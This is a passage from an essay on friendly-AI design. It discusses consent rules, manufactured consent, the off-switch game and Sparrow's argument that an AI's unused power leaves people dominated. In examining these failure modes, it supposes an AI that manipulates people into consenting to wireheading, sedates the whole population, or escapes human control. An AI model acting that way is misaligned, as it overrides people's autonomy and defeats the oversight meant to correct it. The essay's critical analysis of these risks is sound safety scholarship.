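This guidance addresses the milder problems that existing chatbots cause, and its concern for both well-being and autonomy is sensible. Its appeal to what people would endorse on reflection resembles Yudkowsky's idea on a much smaller scale. It has a similar weakness, since a model that talks to someone every day can influence her reflections.

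Written guidance also doesn't show how models behave. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude from before Anthropic published the new constitution, so their results can't show whether it helped. Repeating the analysis on later conversations would give some evidence. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except for the passages on dependence and autonomy, and compare how they treat people who want to hand over their decisions.

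### Consent as a fixed rule

Designers could forbid an AI from altering anyone's brain or putting anyone to sleep without their consent, however much good the AI expected to do. If the rule also covered other ways of reshaping desires, it would protect people from all three kinds of pacification, and the AI could follow it without a correct theory of happiness.

A rule against interfering with people has to restrict what the AI itself does. If the AI instead tried to minimise how often anyone interfered with anyone else, it could interfere once by putting the whole population to sleep, because sleeping people don't interfere with each other.

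A consent requirement also needs a standard of proof. If the standard were 99% confidence, and the AI acted on eight billion people with exactly that confidence in each case, about 80 million of them would not have consented. If it had to be certain, it could never act. Some people also can't consent. Yudkowsky points out that babies have no wish to grow into adults, so an AI that followed only their wishes might never let them grow up.

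A more serious problem is that the AI may be able to manufacture consent without tampering with anyone's brain. It could make bliss sound appealing and leave out what people would lose, or ask each person when they were loneliest. An AI that ran the economy could make ordinary life so dreary that people asked to be wireheaded.

One answer, borrowed from the last design in Everitt and colleagues' grid, is to count consent only if the person would also have given it had the AI followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as answering her questions truthfully and otherwise leaving her alone. Her consent in the dreary economy wouldn't count, because she wouldn't have asked for the jar if the AI hadn't spoiled her life. But, as with the natural shifts reward, the AI would have to know what she would have said without its influence.

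It would also help to have people independent of the AI explain the choice, and to let anyone who accepted try the new life before making a final decision. These steps would make consent harder to fake, though a superintelligence might still find a way. They wouldn't stop people from choosing bliss one at a time. Weijers's surveys suggest that many would follow their families and friends into an experience machine, and a rule requiring consent gives the AI no reason to prevent that.

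### Power that the AI never uses

Sparrow argues that people would be unfree under an AI that could overrule them whenever it liked, even if it always respected their consent. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which holds that one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does.

Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power would still be arbitrary even if it only interfered in people's interests, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can challenge its decisions and, if they remain unconvinced, stop them. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even if it asked people what they wanted and carried out their decisions, like a civil service, they would still depend on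 its willingness to listen.

The off-switch game illustrates his point. The robot can always act without asking, and the switch works only because the robot prefers to leave it alone. If a path-specific AI or an AI with a rule about consent could escape human control, its safeguard would also work only as long as the AI preferred to keep it.

Some people will reject this account of freedom in favor of negative liberty, the view that people are free as long as nobody actually stops them from doing what they want. On that view, power that an AI never uses doesn't make people less free. Sparrow suspects that this view appeals to people working on friendly AI partly because powerful technology companies fund them. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. His claim that people would live differently under such a power is more persuasive. Pettit says that free citizens can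 look each other in the eye. People who knew that an AI could do as it liked with them might instead try to please it, as dogs and cats do with their owners, and find it hard to make long-term plans.

An AI's unused power is also dangerous, on any theory of freedom, if its objective is slightly wrong, because it may use that power later. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the AI's design made it impossible for it ever to want to act against them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives permanent would also make any mistake in them permanent. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But he thinks that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it at all.
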